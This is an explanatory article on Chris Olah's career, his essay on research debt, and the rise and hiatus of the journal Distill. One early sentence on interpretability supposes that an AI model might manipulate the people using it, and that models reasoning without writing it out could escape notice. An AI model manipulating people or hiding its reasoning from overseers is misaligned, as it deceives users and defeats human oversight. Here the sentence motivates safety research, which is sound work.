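# Chris Olah on Research Debt, the Journal Distill and a Research Career Without a Degree

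## The interview and the career it looks back on

Chris Olah is a Canadian machine learning researcher and a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. He has no university degree, and has spent most of his working life studying what happens inside neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all of today's AI. On 11 August 2021 the 80,000 Hours Podcast released Wiblin and Harris's *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* (2021), an interview with him about how he built this career. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was then head of research at 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers. Keiran Harris produced the episode.

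The interview was number 108 in the series and the second of two episodes with Olah. Episode 107, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, had come out a week earlier and dealt with his technical work. Olah had never given a long interview before. He and Wiblin recorded more than one session, had too much material for a single episode, and divided it by subject. The second episode mostly covers Olah's path into the field, his advice to people who want to follow him, and Distill, an online journal he co-founded to publish unusually clear explanations of machine learning.

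### Neural networks and interpretability

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a stored number called a weight, adds up the products and passes a result to the next layer. In a network that sorts photographs, the first layer receives the pixels and the last gives a score to each possible label. A computer sets the weights through training. It starts with random weights, runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the output closer. It repeats this many times. The result is a very long list of numbers that the network can use to recognise a dog, for example.

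Anyone who has the list of a neural network's weights can look at every number in it. This helps very little, because a single weight means almost nothing on its own and the network's abilities come from how huge numbers of them combine. Olah finds it bizarre that engineers now routinely produce software that does things no engineer knows how to program. People have tried and failed to write programs by hand that classify images or translate text as well as a neural network does. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas" (2026)*, a speech at the Vatican, he said that people understand airplanes because they designed every part, whereas AI models "are grown".

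Interpretability is research into what happens inside a trained network and why it gives the outputs it does. Researchers use the word for different kinds of work, and Olah's resembles reverse engineering. He finds out what individual neurons respond to, then traces the weights between them until he can write down the procedure they carry out together. One of his examples in the 80,000 Hours episode on his technical work is a neuron in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. The neuron fires at photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and an image of his written name. Olah thinks someone who understands a piece of a network should be able to write its weights by hand, which is a demanding standard. In 2021 the largest piece that he and his colleagues had carefully understood contained about 50,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers, mostly weights), while the largest language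 models had hundreds of billions. Olah called this gap the main downside of his approach, but was optimistic about closing it.

He gives two reasons for caring, curiosity and safety. People who can see how a model arrives at its behaviour have some chance of noticing if it is manipulating them. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued a full account of how networks work, but has moved over the past year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the change is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who only read the output may miss more.

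### Toronto, 3D printing and the Thiel Fellowship

In high school Olah joined HackLab, a community technology space in Toronto. When the G20 summit came to the city, police raided the home of another member, who had been recording the locations of temporary security cameras, and mistook his hobby chemistry and electronics lab for a bomb workshop. Olah, then a first-year student at the University of Toronto, went to the bail hearings and later took a year off to attend the trial. The court acquitted the man of all charges.

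Wiblin says in his introduction that Olah left university in 2009, and elsewhere he gives the year as 2008. Neither year can be right, because the G20 leaders met in Toronto in June 2010, and Olah took his year off only after his acquaintance had spent a year under house arrest. That points to 2011. The dates in a Fortune profile, *Who is Chris Olah?* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), are consistent with this. Olah studied mathematics at university for about a year and received a fellowship a year after that, in 2012.

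Olah worked on 3D printers during the months when nothing happened in the court case. At first he designed the machines. Then he and a friend started a company to write open-source design software for them, because he thought commercial tools made the technology hard for ordinary people to use. He hoped that a printer that could print another printer would spread very cheaply, and that anything it could make would then be close to free for everyone. He designed a printable vacuum cleaner and worked on printable microscopes.

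He applied for the Thiel Fellowship on the strength of such projects. The investor Peter Thiel had set it up to pay people under 20 to pursue their own work instead of going to university. The fellowship gave him $100,000 and two years to do as he liked, and it won over the adults around him, who had opposed his earlier choices. He had no visa to live in the United States, so he stayed in Canada and occasionally visited the San Francisco Bay Area.

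In 2012 or 2013, Olah had dinner with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. A friend, Dario Amodei, had brought them together. Amodei was then a graduate student and was donating what Olah calls "probably a fiscally irresponsible amount" of his stipend to GiveWell. Olah explained how open-source tools would bring 3D printers to everybody and perhaps end scarcity. Karnofsky said he did not think the project was valuable, but it looked like a great way for Olah to develop skills.

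Olah was miffed and took a few years to agree. He no longer remembers Karnofsky's exact argument, but by 2021 he could give a good one himself. He doubted that cheap printers would ever spread as he had imagined, and he had concluded that the lack of free design software was not what held them back. A self-copying printer might also print 80 percent of its own parts, but the rest, which Olah and his fellow builders called "vitamins", were the hard ones, so most of the apparent progress was an illusion.

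Olah left 3D printing about a year into the fellowship. He says the dinner conversation contributed only a little to this, and Karnofsky never suggested machine learning. Olah's main collaborator had dropped out, which also mattered, but the stronger influence was Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer he knew in Toronto. Nielsen was working on a textbook about neural networks and held a series of seminars to practise for it. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues at the University of Toronto had won a leading image recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, and the field was about to grow very fast. Olah came to the seminars and became preoccupied with what was going on inside neural networks.

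Nielsen then took him on informally, and for six months or a year treated him much like one of his own graduate students. Olah says this helped him mature a great deal as a researcher. He began writing to laboratories to ask whether he could visit, and gave talks about results that he describes as "very modestly interesting". One email, which took him a week to write, led to an offer of a doctoral place with Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer in Montreal, but he turned it down. He cautions that the field was much smaller then and easier to get into.

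### Google Brain and DeepDream

One of those talks was at Google, and after it Jeff Dean, one of the company's most senior engineers, offered Olah an internship at Google Brain, its deep learning group. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 set Olah's story circulating online, and Dean posted his own recollection of the hiring. Jay (2026) reports it in translation in *200亿美元…史上最贵AI自媒体*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Dean recalls that Google's internship staff asked which university Olah attended, and that he had to tell them Olah attended none, held a fellowship for dropping out, and had no right to work in California either. Dean tells it as a joke, more than a decade later, but the part about the visa matches what Olah says himself.

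The internship lasted two years, and a full-time job followed. Google Brain had about 30 people at the time. The other interns were doctoral students much older than Olah, and several of his colleagues had children his age. He did some work on generative models, which produce images or other data, and contributed to TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks. When Wiblin lists TensorFlow among his achievements, Olah corrects him and calls his role "very minor". He spent most of his time writing blog posts that explained machine learning and trying to see what networks were doing. By his own account, many of these attempts did not work very well. Few other people were trying, and one of them, Alex Mordvintsev, became a close collaborator.

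In 2015 Mordvintsev found the effect that became DeepDream. Olah heard him give a talk about it and dropped all his other work. Whereas training changes a network's weights, DeepDream keeps them fixed and changes the image. The computer picks a layer, works out which small changes to the pixels would make the neurons in that layer fire more strongly, makes those changes, and repeats. Whatever the layer responds to gradually appears in the picture. The network had learned from many photographs of animals, and clouds or landscapes filled with eyes, psychedelic colours and what Olah calls "dog slugs".

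The images spread far beyond the field, and they could also be informative. Olah found that he could apply the same procedure to a single label, such as "barbell", to generate the picture the network would most confidently give that label. The resulting barbells had arms attached. The network relied partly on arms to recognise barbells, presumably because its training photographs so often showed someone lifting one, and a list of its correct and incorrect answers would hardly have revealed this.

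Olah looks back on DeepDream with some regret. People were excited for a month or two, and psychologists wrote to him about its likeness to drug-induced hallucinations, but he and his colleagues did not yet understand what they had found and could not turn the attention into progress. He compares DeepDream to somebody first holding up a warped piece of glass and noticing that parts of the view looked bigger. The microscope in this comparison is feature visualization, a later refinement of the technique that shows much more clearly what a given part of a network responds to. He adds that feature visualization also built on other people's work.

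During his years at Google, Olah also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with Amodei and several others, and launched Distill with his co-founders in March 2017. The paper broke the broad worry about AI accidents into problems that researchers could work on. Wiblin's introductions to both episodes incorrectly date the journal to 2018, but Jay gives the correct month.

The length of Olah's time at Google is harder to settle. Wiblin says four years in his introduction but later suggests six, and Olah answers that it was five and something, "maybe six". Quiroz-Gutierrez says he was there for three years from 2015. Since Olah moved to OpenAI in 2018, a stay of six years would have begun in 2012, when he was still in Toronto writing software for 3D printers. Only three or four years fits the rest of his story. The episode is a good source for what happened and in what order, but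 its dates are rather weak evidence.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

After a few years at Google, Olah had a clear and, he says, very idiosyncratic idea of how interpretability research should proceed, and he wanted to build a group around it. He also wanted to publish results as they came and let outsiders join in, because he saw no downside to doing this kind of research publicly. He discussed this with Dean and his manager, who both supported him, and all three agreed that Google was probably not the best place for it.

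At OpenAI he founded the Clarity team. Its central project, which the team called the circuits agenda, was to try to understand networks completely by studying small groups of connected neurons one at a time. The first article in the series, *Zoom In*, appeared in March 2020. The Spider-Man neuron featured in a later article, from March 2021. Olah had left OpenAI by then, in December 2020, with colleagues including Amodei, the friend from the dinner with Karnofsky. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, they left over concerns about AI safety. The group founded Anthropic, with Amodei as chief executive, only months before the two podcast episodes came out.

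Olah still does the same work there. "I lead a research team that studies the internal structure of these models," he said at the Vatican in May 2026.

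## Research debt: what it is and why it grows

In March 2017, while still at Google, Olah set out the idea behind his explanatory blog posts in the essay *Research Debt*. He wrote most of it, and Shan Carter illustrated it. *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) compares reaching the front of a research field to climbing a mountain. Newcomers struggle through earlier results and techniques, reach the top, and add a few stones of their own, which makes the climb longer for the next person. Mathematicians have done this for centuries, and their subject now has so many steep peaks that nobody could climb them all in a lifetime.

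Research debt is Olah's term for the explaining and refining of ideas that a field has left undone, which makes each newcomer work harder to learn it. Many researchers are proud of how long their field takes to learn and treat that as a measure of what it has achieved. Olah thinks it often takes so long because earlier researchers could have written outstanding tutorials, reviews and textbooks but mostly did not.

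Research debt is named after technical debt, a programmers' term for the extra work that hastily written code causes later. A team rushing to release a feature may leave its code undocumented and full of confusing variable names, which slows down everyone who later builds on it. The comparison is a good one, except that a software company usually has to deal with its own bad code. A researcher who publishes a barely readable paper still gets the result and the credit, while the work of understanding it falls to other people, many of whom have not entered the field yet.

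### Four forms of debt

The essay lists four forms of research debt. *Distillation & Pedagogy*, the AI Alignment Forum's reference page for AI safety researchers, quotes the list in full. The first form is poor exposition, where an important idea has no good explanation. *Distilling Research at Scale* (Oderinwale, 2025) gives the example of t-SNE, a method for drawing complicated data as a flat map. Someone who reads about it in an applied paper will learn which settings worked, but probably not why the researchers chose t-SNE or how it compares with other methods.

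Undigested ideas are correct but rough, because nobody has found the right language or analogies for them. In his 1993 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston recalls what mathematicians had to write before they had the word "manifold". They explained that near any solution of their equations they could introduce coordinates, provided that at least one of ten determinants was not zero. Thurston says experts may not have learned anything from the new word, but it made the idea far easier to pass on.

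Bad abstractions and notation survive because a field tends to keep the first version it gets. For example, an object with extra electrons has a negative charge because scientists fixed the signs before anyone knew about electrons. Olah and Carter also say pi is the wrong constant. It is the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, but most formulas use the radius, so many of them contain the factor 2π.

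The last form is noise, which means there are too many papers and no easy way to filter or summarise them. A reader who wants a one-sentence summary of a paper often has to struggle through all of it. Olah and Carter think noise is the main way experts experience research debt.

Clearing most research debt takes more than better prose. Olah and Carter use "research distillation" to mean reworking existing ideas until they are easy to understand and use, and they say it often changes the ideas themselves. It can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, so they conclude that a field cannot hand the job to less skilled writers or leave it to one textbook author, who would have too much to cover. They also point out that some researchers have a much more developed version of an idea in their heads than anyone has published.

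It is harder to separate debt from real difficulty. The essay's claim that "the climb is a mountain of debt", taken literally, leaves no room for ideas that are simply hard. Olah made a more careful claim to Wiblin four years later, that the climb is *often* a sign of missing explanation. The blogger drossbucket, who had left physics after finishing a thesis, wrote a sympathetic response called *Research debt, double distilled* (2017). She accepts that one person can probably never again range across all of mathematics, but thinks a lot of compression is still possible. Her view is easier to defend than the essay's slogan. It also means that nobody can say in advance how large a field's debt is, because people find out how simple an idea can be only after someone has simplified it.

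### The cost of explaining and the cost of understanding

Olah and Carter call the effort of getting an idea across "interpretive labor." They credit the phrase to the anthropologist David Graeber's book *The Utopia of Rules* and a post by Elizabeth Van Nostrand, both from 2015. The explainer and the audience share this labor, and either can do more to spare the other. But a writer explains an idea once, while every reader has to understand it separately.

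Suppose each of N researchers spends *a* hours a year explaining their own work and *b* hours understanding each colleague's work. The field then spends aN hours explaining and bN(N − 1) hours understanding. Explaining time grows in proportion to the number of researchers, while understanding time grows roughly with its square, because each new researcher has to follow everyone else's work and everyone else has to follow theirs.

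The figures below are invented to illustrate this. In one version of the field, researchers explain their work briefly, and in the other they spend four times as long explaining it.

| Researchers in the field | Hours each, brief explanations (a = 10, b = 5) | Hours each, careful explanations (a = 40, b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 48 |
| 11 | 60 | 60 |
| 39 | 200 | 116 |
| 81 | 410 | 200 |

Careful explanation takes more time than it saves in a field of fewer than 11 people, breaks even at 11 and saves time in larger fields. If everyone can spare 200 hours a year, a field can grow to 39 people with brief explanations or 81 with careful ones. Beyond that size, people can't keep up, so they specialise and the field splits. Olah therefore thinks the quality of explanation limits how large a field can grow before it fragments.

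The debt builds up even when everyone would be better off without it, because the time a researcher spends on careful explanations saves time only for other people. In the same example, if only one person in the field of 39 switches to careful explanations, she spends 30 extra hours and saves her 38 colleagues 3 hours each, or 114 in total. Olah and Carter doubt that many good researchers want their work to look difficult. They think taking time away from getting results isn't worthwhile for most people, particularly as those who do explain lack support and credit.

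Olah also thinks an explanation becomes much more valuable once it is the best one available. Improving a piece of writing usually brings smaller and smaller gains, but a tutorial that becomes the best on its topic can go from a thousand readers to a million. His own most-read work, a tutorial on LSTMs (a type of neural network for sequences such as text), has been read several million times. He told Wiblin that this sometimes makes him a little sad. Saving one second for each of a million readers saves about 278 hours, so even small revisions were worth making. Some readers only switch from the second-best tutorial, though, and they gain just the difference between the two. People who would otherwise have given up gain much more, and Wiblin suggested that good explanations bring in more of them.

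### Why experts explain badly

Olah describes a pattern he finds mysterious. An expert works hard on an explanation, but readers cannot follow it. The expert revises it and it gets worse, yet it still looks perfectly clear to the expert.

Olah's theory is that the expert author has two things the reader lacks, free working memory and motivation. Working memory holds whatever a person is thinking about, and Olah, who says he is no psychologist, puts its size at about seven items. The expert memorised the terms long ago and has all of that space free, while the reader must fill it with new definitions and then has no room left to connect them. An expert who answers complaints by adding detail therefore makes the problem worse. The expert is also motivated, because they know why the idea is worth the trouble and have already got through the hard parts.

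Most of Olah's remedies reduce the load on memory. A diagram keeps information on the page so the reader does not have to remember it. Notes on an equation, or short reminders in the margin, save the reader from looking back. A writer can also arrange the material so that fewer passages depend on much earlier ones, and drop terms the reader does not need. Olah does not want writers to simplify by leaving out the important part. He offers less advice on motivation, and even less on finding a clear way to think about a subject, which he considers half of a good explanation. His own method is to stay annoyed with his understanding until it "feels nice".

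Thurston noticed both problems in mathematics lectures 25 years earlier. Much of the audience gets lost within five minutes and sits politely through the other 55, or loses interest because the speaker starts on technical details without explaining why they matter. In the comments under her post, drossbucket adds a cause that Olah leaves out, which is that once she has understood something, it starts to seem obvious and boring, and writing it up becomes unpleasant. She thinks the best time to explain an idea is while it is still exciting, which would favour people who have just learned it over experts.

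### Thurston and the emptying of a field

Olah gave Wiblin an extreme case from Thurston's essay. As Olah described it, a researcher can kill a field by proving all the easier results, not explaining them, and leaving. Other researchers can't earn credit for redoing the work, and they can't build on it because it is too hard to understand.

Thurston was writing about his first subject, the theory of foliations. A foliation divides a space into thin layers, like the pages of a book. As a graduate student he began proving dramatic theorems about them, faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the field, and some advised students to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out". People told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field.

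The story is real, but Olah's version differs from it in several ways. Thurston did publish his most important theorems, in what he calls respectable papers. He also insists that many approachable questions remained, that the few people who stayed did interesting work, and that parts of the theory were still thriving when he wrote. He regrets the lost progress in neighbouring areas, which he thinks would have developed much faster if more people had kept working on foliations.

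Thurston gives two reasons why other mathematicians left foliation theory. The first, which supports Olah, is that the papers relied on background that few readers shared, and newcomers found the key proofs too hard to learn. The second, which better writing would not have solved, is that mathematicians want credit for theorems and Thurston was taking most of it.

When Thurston moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he began to explain more and to leave more credit for other people. He sent notes on his ways of thinking to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and he was slow to publish some of his proofs so that others could find their own. The field flourished, but because he made both changes at once, we can't tell from his experience which mattered more. The notes were still difficult. Readers told him they were beautiful, and that a seminar had just spent three weeks on the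 details of one section.

Thurston also had a reason to tell the story this way. He was answering the mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised him for announcing a grand result without publishing a full proof. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often quote his essay without this context. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn agree that he has found real weaknesses in how mathematicians communicate, but they think he avoids addressing the need for a reliable written record. A field that shares ideas through notes and conversation can leave another kind of debt, in the form of proofs that nobody has written down.

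### How much of the difficulty is debt?

Olah believes research debt is getting worse and is worst in older fields. Wiblin suggested that in some fields people cannot contribute until they are 35 or 40, but he gave no data. But he also said the oldest material is often the best explained, because schools have taught it to so many people.

Plavén-Sigray, Matheson and colleagues (2017), in *The readability of scientific texts is decreasing over time*, analysed 709,577 abstracts published between 1881 and 2015 in 123 journals, mostly in biology and medicine. They scored each abstract with a formula based on the length of its words and sentences. A text that scores 100 suits a child of 10 or 11, and one that scores below zero is beyond the level of a college graduate. The share of abstracts scoring below zero rose from 14 percent in 1960 to 22 percent in 2015.

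Scientific papers may have become harder to read because their subjects have become more complicated. Plavén-Sigray and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they also found growing use of general words such as "furthermore" and "novel", which new discoveries don't require. They cite an experiment in which academics understood scientific abstracts better when the abstracts had been rewritten to be more readable. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that readability has also declined in machine learning, more steeply than in the other fields compared, although some other measures of style improved.

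This is decent evidence that exposition is getting worse, but weak evidence about research debt as a whole. A formula that counts syllables doesn't measure whether anyone has digested the idea, and an abstract full of short words can still present a bad abstraction.

Authors also seem to lose little by writing badly. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) reviews studies of readability and citations, including one of 4.3 million articles, and finds that harder-to-read abstracts tend to get more citations. This does not prove that difficult writing itself attracts citations, because important work may need more technical words.

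Thurston describes another way the debt can grow, which doesn't depend on bad writing. While a group of mathematicians is active, its members maintain their real ways of thinking by talking to one another, and their papers record mainly the formal part. Later, newcomers learn from the papers and take them literally. The formalism gradually replaces the original understanding unless someone rediscovers how the group thought.

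The cost model's weaker premise is that everybody in a field must understand everybody else. Hardly anyone tries to. Thurston says that mathematicians often want a result only to quote it and rely on it. The effort needed to understand a result also varies greatly with the audience. He could explain parts of his proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first, and for other parts it was the other way round.

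If each researcher follows only some of the others, the time each one spends keeping up stops growing with the field, and the field has no maximum size. Good explanations still let people read more widely. In the example, 200 hours would let each person follow 38 colleagues with brief explanations or 80 with careful ones, however many people the field contained.

This also makes specialisation look less like a failure. Olah and Carter call it a defence mechanism, but Thurston finds that mathematicians communicate very well within a subfield, where they can often explain a major proof in minutes. Understanding is lost between subfields, where mathematicians give up on even each other's basic concepts.

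### AI and the two sides of the cost

In 2026 a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture gave mathematicians a very pure example of an undigested idea. The conjecture held that if a map built from polynomial formulas never sends two nearby points to the same place, it never sends any two points to the same place. The counterexample, which came from the AI model Fable, proved this false in three dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao discussed it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. It is quick to check, since its formulas send three different points to the same place. But it looks like a miracle, because about 1,300 coefficients have to vanish for it to work, while a typical polynomial of that degree has only 120 to adjust.

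Tao tried to remove as many miracles as he could. He rebuilt the map from a simple operation, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic splits into three linear factors. Any one of them can serve as the linear polynomial, with the other two making up the quadratic, so three different pairs give the same product, which explains the three points. He still has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for one step, which shows that a certain curved space is really ordinary three-dimensional space.

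Others had already explained the example in more geometric terms, and Tao used a chatbot to talk through the problem and check calculations. AI therefore created this debt and then helped to clear it. But the conjecture was famous, and few results will get this much attention from someone like Tao.

*Explaining the New Policies*, written by the organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, for its 2027 meeting, warns that AI lets people produce papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the area. In Olah's model, the author understands the work and only has to explain it. If the author doesn't understand it, the first reader has to do all the interpretive labor.

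The number of papers is growing too. STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years, despite a new limit of five per author. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, went from 12,000 submissions for 2025 to 60,000 for 2027. In the worked example, suppose AI makes explaining take no time, but everyone publishes twice as much, so following a colleague takes 10 hours instead of 5. The 200-hour budget now supports 21 people instead of 39. To make up for this, AI would have to almost halve the time it takes to understand a paper.

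It might, since a reader can now ask a chatbot about any passage. The evidence on AI's own writing is less encouraging. *Not too long do read* (2025) compared very short summaries of papers with the original abstracts. Summaries by language models scored as harder to read than the abstracts on all seven readability formulas tested, while summaries by human researchers scored as slightly easier. Newer models may well do better. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) finds that the reading level of AI research abstracts has risen faster since 2022, by about half a school grade more each year than before, mostly because of longer words.

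The timing suggests that AI writing tools are responsible but does not prove it. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) finds a similar decline at a conference on human–computer interaction, but the conference had removed its page limits in 2021, and the study cannot separate the effect of that change from the effect of AI tools. *A Structural Shift in the Readability of Ophthalmology Abstracts in Late 2023* gives stronger evidence, because the decline it found was about three times as steep for authors in countries where English is not the native language, who presumably have more reason to use such tools.

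STOC has responded by requiring a video of 20 to 30 minutes with each submission. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a human author must appear in it and present the work. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, regardless of the paper's technical merits. The video tests whether an author understands the work, but it stays private, so it doesn't help anyone outside the review understand it.

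Oderinwale would rather make explanations reusable. A researcher who applied t-SNE could embed an existing interactive explanation in their paper, just as programmers reuse one another's code. One person's work would then help the readers of many papers. Oderinwale calls tools that make technical research understandable "cognitive compilers", and the main example is Distill.

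## Distill: the case for a journal of explanations and why its editors gave it up

Olah and Carter launched Distill on 20 March 2017, when both worked at Google Brain. On the same day Olah explained on his blog, colah (2017), why he would stop writing about deep learning there. People had read the blog's articles more than two million times, and some university courses used them. But most had taken him 50 to 200 hours each, and for about a year he had worried that such work was somehow illegitimate. He thought his main contribution to research was that he could both draw and understand machine learning. Others who wrote explanations told him they had similar doubts and felt the same pressure to work on something else.

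Olah answered these doubts with the idea of research debt. If unexplained work holds a field back, explaining it is a real contribution, and he hoped a journal would get institutions to agree.

### The theory of impact

The argument for the journal was that many researchers want to write good explanations or build interactive diagrams, but hold back because this work rarely helps anyone get hired or promoted, at least at universities. If a peer-reviewed journal published such work, institutions would treat it as a proper academic contribution, and more people would do it. The editors later called this their theory of impact. Olah described Distill to Wiblin as an adaptor between "weird artifacts" and the traditional academic system.

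Distill therefore had to look like a journal. It had the serial number that libraries use for periodicals, and each article got a permanent identifier. Nielsen (2017) pointed out in *Distill* that articles would also appear in Google Scholar, which would help authors get credit. Nielsen, whose seminars had drawn Olah into the field, sat on the journal's steering committee. The editors rejected work that closely resembled something already published, because they did not want Distill to become a place for blog posts accompanying the real papers.

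Olah also wanted a neutral place to publish. On a personal blog, most of the credit goes to the owner, and a company's blog excludes outside collaborators.

In *Distill*, Carter and Olah (2017) announced tools for making interactive articles and a prize for outstanding explanations, along with the journal itself. According to Distill's prize page, each award would be worth $10,000, from an initial endowment of $125,000. Olah gave $25,000, and the rest came from Jeff Dean, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, the AI company DeepMind and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

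### An article about momentum

A Distill article is a web page with interactive diagrams. The editors' favourite example was Gabriel Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017), which explains a method for training neural networks and solving similar problems.

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights *w* a small distance in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If *g* is the slope of the error and α is the step size, the new weights are *w* − α*g*. Momentum also uses earlier slopes. At each step, the computer updates a running total *z* to β*z* + *g*, then moves the weights to *w* − α*z*. When β is zero, this is ordinary gradient descent.

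Goh accepts the usual picture of momentum as a heavy ball rolling downhill, but thinks it leaves too much out, such as why momentum allows larger steps and why it creates oscillations of its own. He works through a simple bowl-shaped error surface, where the error splits into independent parts, each along a direction with its own steepness λ. Each step of gradient descent, with step size α, multiplies each part by 1 − αλ, so the part shrinks only if αλ is between 0 and 2. A step size small enough for the steepest direction makes progress in the flattest one very slow. Momentum raises the upper limit on αλ from 2 to 2 + 2β, where β is the momentum coefficient, so the limit nearly doubles when β is close to 1.

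In one of Goh's diagrams, the steepest direction is 100 times as steep as the flattest. With the best settings, his formulas imply that each step of gradient descent eventually leaves about 98 percent of the error, and each step with momentum about 82 percent, so momentum needs roughly a tenth as many steps. Readers can drag sliders for α and β and watch the parts of the error shrink at different speeds. The editors reported that Goh found gaps in his own understanding while building one of the diagrams. Olah and Carter had written that distillation often changes the ideas themselves, and this is a small example.

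### The record in 2018 and the missing prize

In August 2018, *Distill Update 2018* reported on the journal's first year or so. Distill had published 12 papers, which had attracted over a million readers and averaged 23 citations each. That average would have put it in the top 2 percent of journals in a standard index. The editors called the comparison somewhat unfair, since a journal that publishes very few papers can more easily limit itself to ones with an impact. With only 12 papers, one or two highly cited ones can also raise the average a lot. Some articles linked to notebooks, web pages where readers could rerun and change the code. About 3 percent of those articles' readers opened one.

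The editors had planned to choose the prize winners by the end of February each year, starting in 2018, but they fell behind. Some of the 59 submissions were lecture series many hours long, which the editors had not expected and had no good way to judge. They admitted to perfectionism and aimed to make an award by Thanksgiving.

Distill apparently never awarded the $10,000 prizes that its front page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, still advertises. Neither the journal's prize page nor Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* names a winner, and there seems to be no announcement elsewhere.

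### Mentors who also had to judge

Distill's editors were volunteers with full-time research jobs. They knew that few researchers could design the kind of article they wanted, so they helped authors with diagrams, writing style and structure. In 2018 they estimated that this could take 20 to 80 hours per article. The journal also warned authors on its submission page that an outstanding article would often take them more than 100 hours.

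An editor might spend weeks mentoring an author and then have to decide whether to reject the article. Some editors found this paralysing, and some authors waited a long time for a decision. In 2018 the editors dropped mentoring from their official policy and began to judge articles as submitted.

This did not solve the problem. Three years later, in *Distill Hiatus* (Distill, 2021), the editorial team still described feedback and mentoring as the journal's largest function. Their advice often came too late, because authors had already settled the foundations of the article. When an editor had spent tens of hours on an article, its authors sometimes offered co-authorship, which would have been a fair reward. But an editor who accepted could no longer judge the article independently, and critics already complained that editors published too much in their own journal.

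### The charge of a Google house journal

Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, made this complaint in the most detail in 2018, in *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher?*, a post on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen. He counted 26 authors in Distill's first ten articles, 21 of them Google employees, and reported that 12 of the 26 had been editors. Google owned the journal's web domain. Carter and Olah had called Distill "an independent organization", but Anderson could find no record of it as a legal entity. He emailed the editors and an advisory board member, and nobody answered.

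Anderson's count of editors is wrong. He added up six articles by Olah, five by Carter and one by Arvind Satyanarayan, who became an editor only after his article came out, so he counted three people as 12. Distill's contents list shows 15 different authors and 28 bylines for those ten articles. The figure of 21 Google authors must include the same repeats, since Anderson placed all three editors at Google Brain.

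The complaint still applies when the articles are counted correctly, because Olah or Carter was an author of seven of the ten, a high share for any journal.

The editors never replied to Anderson by name, but they addressed the conflict of interest in both 2018 and 2021. Under the 2018 rules, an outside researcher at arm's length from the authors would handle any article by an editor, and the journal would name that researcher on publication. In 2021 they said they had held back several of their own articles, which they thought readers would have valued, because of how publishing them would look. They argued that few people make interactive articles, so most who do will either edit a journal like Distill or know someone who does. Olah told Wiblin that he had not expected running a journal to get so political.

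This reasonably answers Anderson's question about who judged the articles, but not his question about who owned the journal. On ownership, the later history counts against him. OpenAI's *Distill* shows that a rival laboratory supported the journal from the start. The laboratory had a member on the steering committee, and Brockman contributed to the prize. Distill continued after Olah moved to OpenAI in 2018. He was an author of 6 of the first 10 items on the contents list and 6 of the next 20, excluding editorial notices and counting each series as one item.

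### Why the editors dropped the theory

On 2 July 2021 the editorial team announced that Distill would stop for a year, perhaps indefinitely. Olah's interview with Wiblin came out less than six weeks later, but neither of them mentions the hiatus in it. When Wiblin asked whether the team would shut the journal down, Olah talked about what it had achieved and about its "really large costs". Olah and Wiblin may have recorded the interview before the announcement. The account of burnout comes from the hiatus essay, which Olah wrote with three colleagues.

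He and the other editors no longer thought that lack of credit was the main thing stopping people from writing for Distill. Good interactive articles take an enormous amount of work and an unusual combination of scientific and design skill. Olah told Wiblin that even if a university treated a tutorial like a paper, the tutorial would take five times as much effort, so someone thinking only of their career would write papers instead. The people who do write such tutorials have a strong inner motivation, and he doubted that anyone could create career incentives large enough to replace it. His own blog fits this explanation better than the original theory, since he had spent up to 200 hours on an article without academic credit.

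They had also expected a journal's name to change how institutions saw this kind of work. But flexible institutions judged an article on its merits wherever it appeared, and traditional ones found Distill too strange to count. Olah thinks only a small group in between cared about the journal's name.

The editors had seen the effort at first hand, so their judgement about it deserves considerable trust. Their view of institutions has weaker support, because they gave no figures on hiring or promotion and Olah has spent his research career at companies, where academic credit matters less.

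Burnout added to these doubts. The editors blamed it on conflicting goals, such as mentoring authors and rejecting them, and on standards they could not meet. They had no clear limit on what they owed an author, so they constantly felt they were falling short. By 2021 their reviews had become almost as slow as an ordinary journal's.

Distill's failure is weak evidence about what a journal with paid staff could do. Full-time editors would have had time to mentor, and one editor could have helped an author while another decided whether to accept the article. Distill was also a poor test of the effect of rewards, since it apparently never paid out the one reward it fully controlled. But money would not have made a traditional department take Distill seriously, and people with both skills would still have been hard to find.

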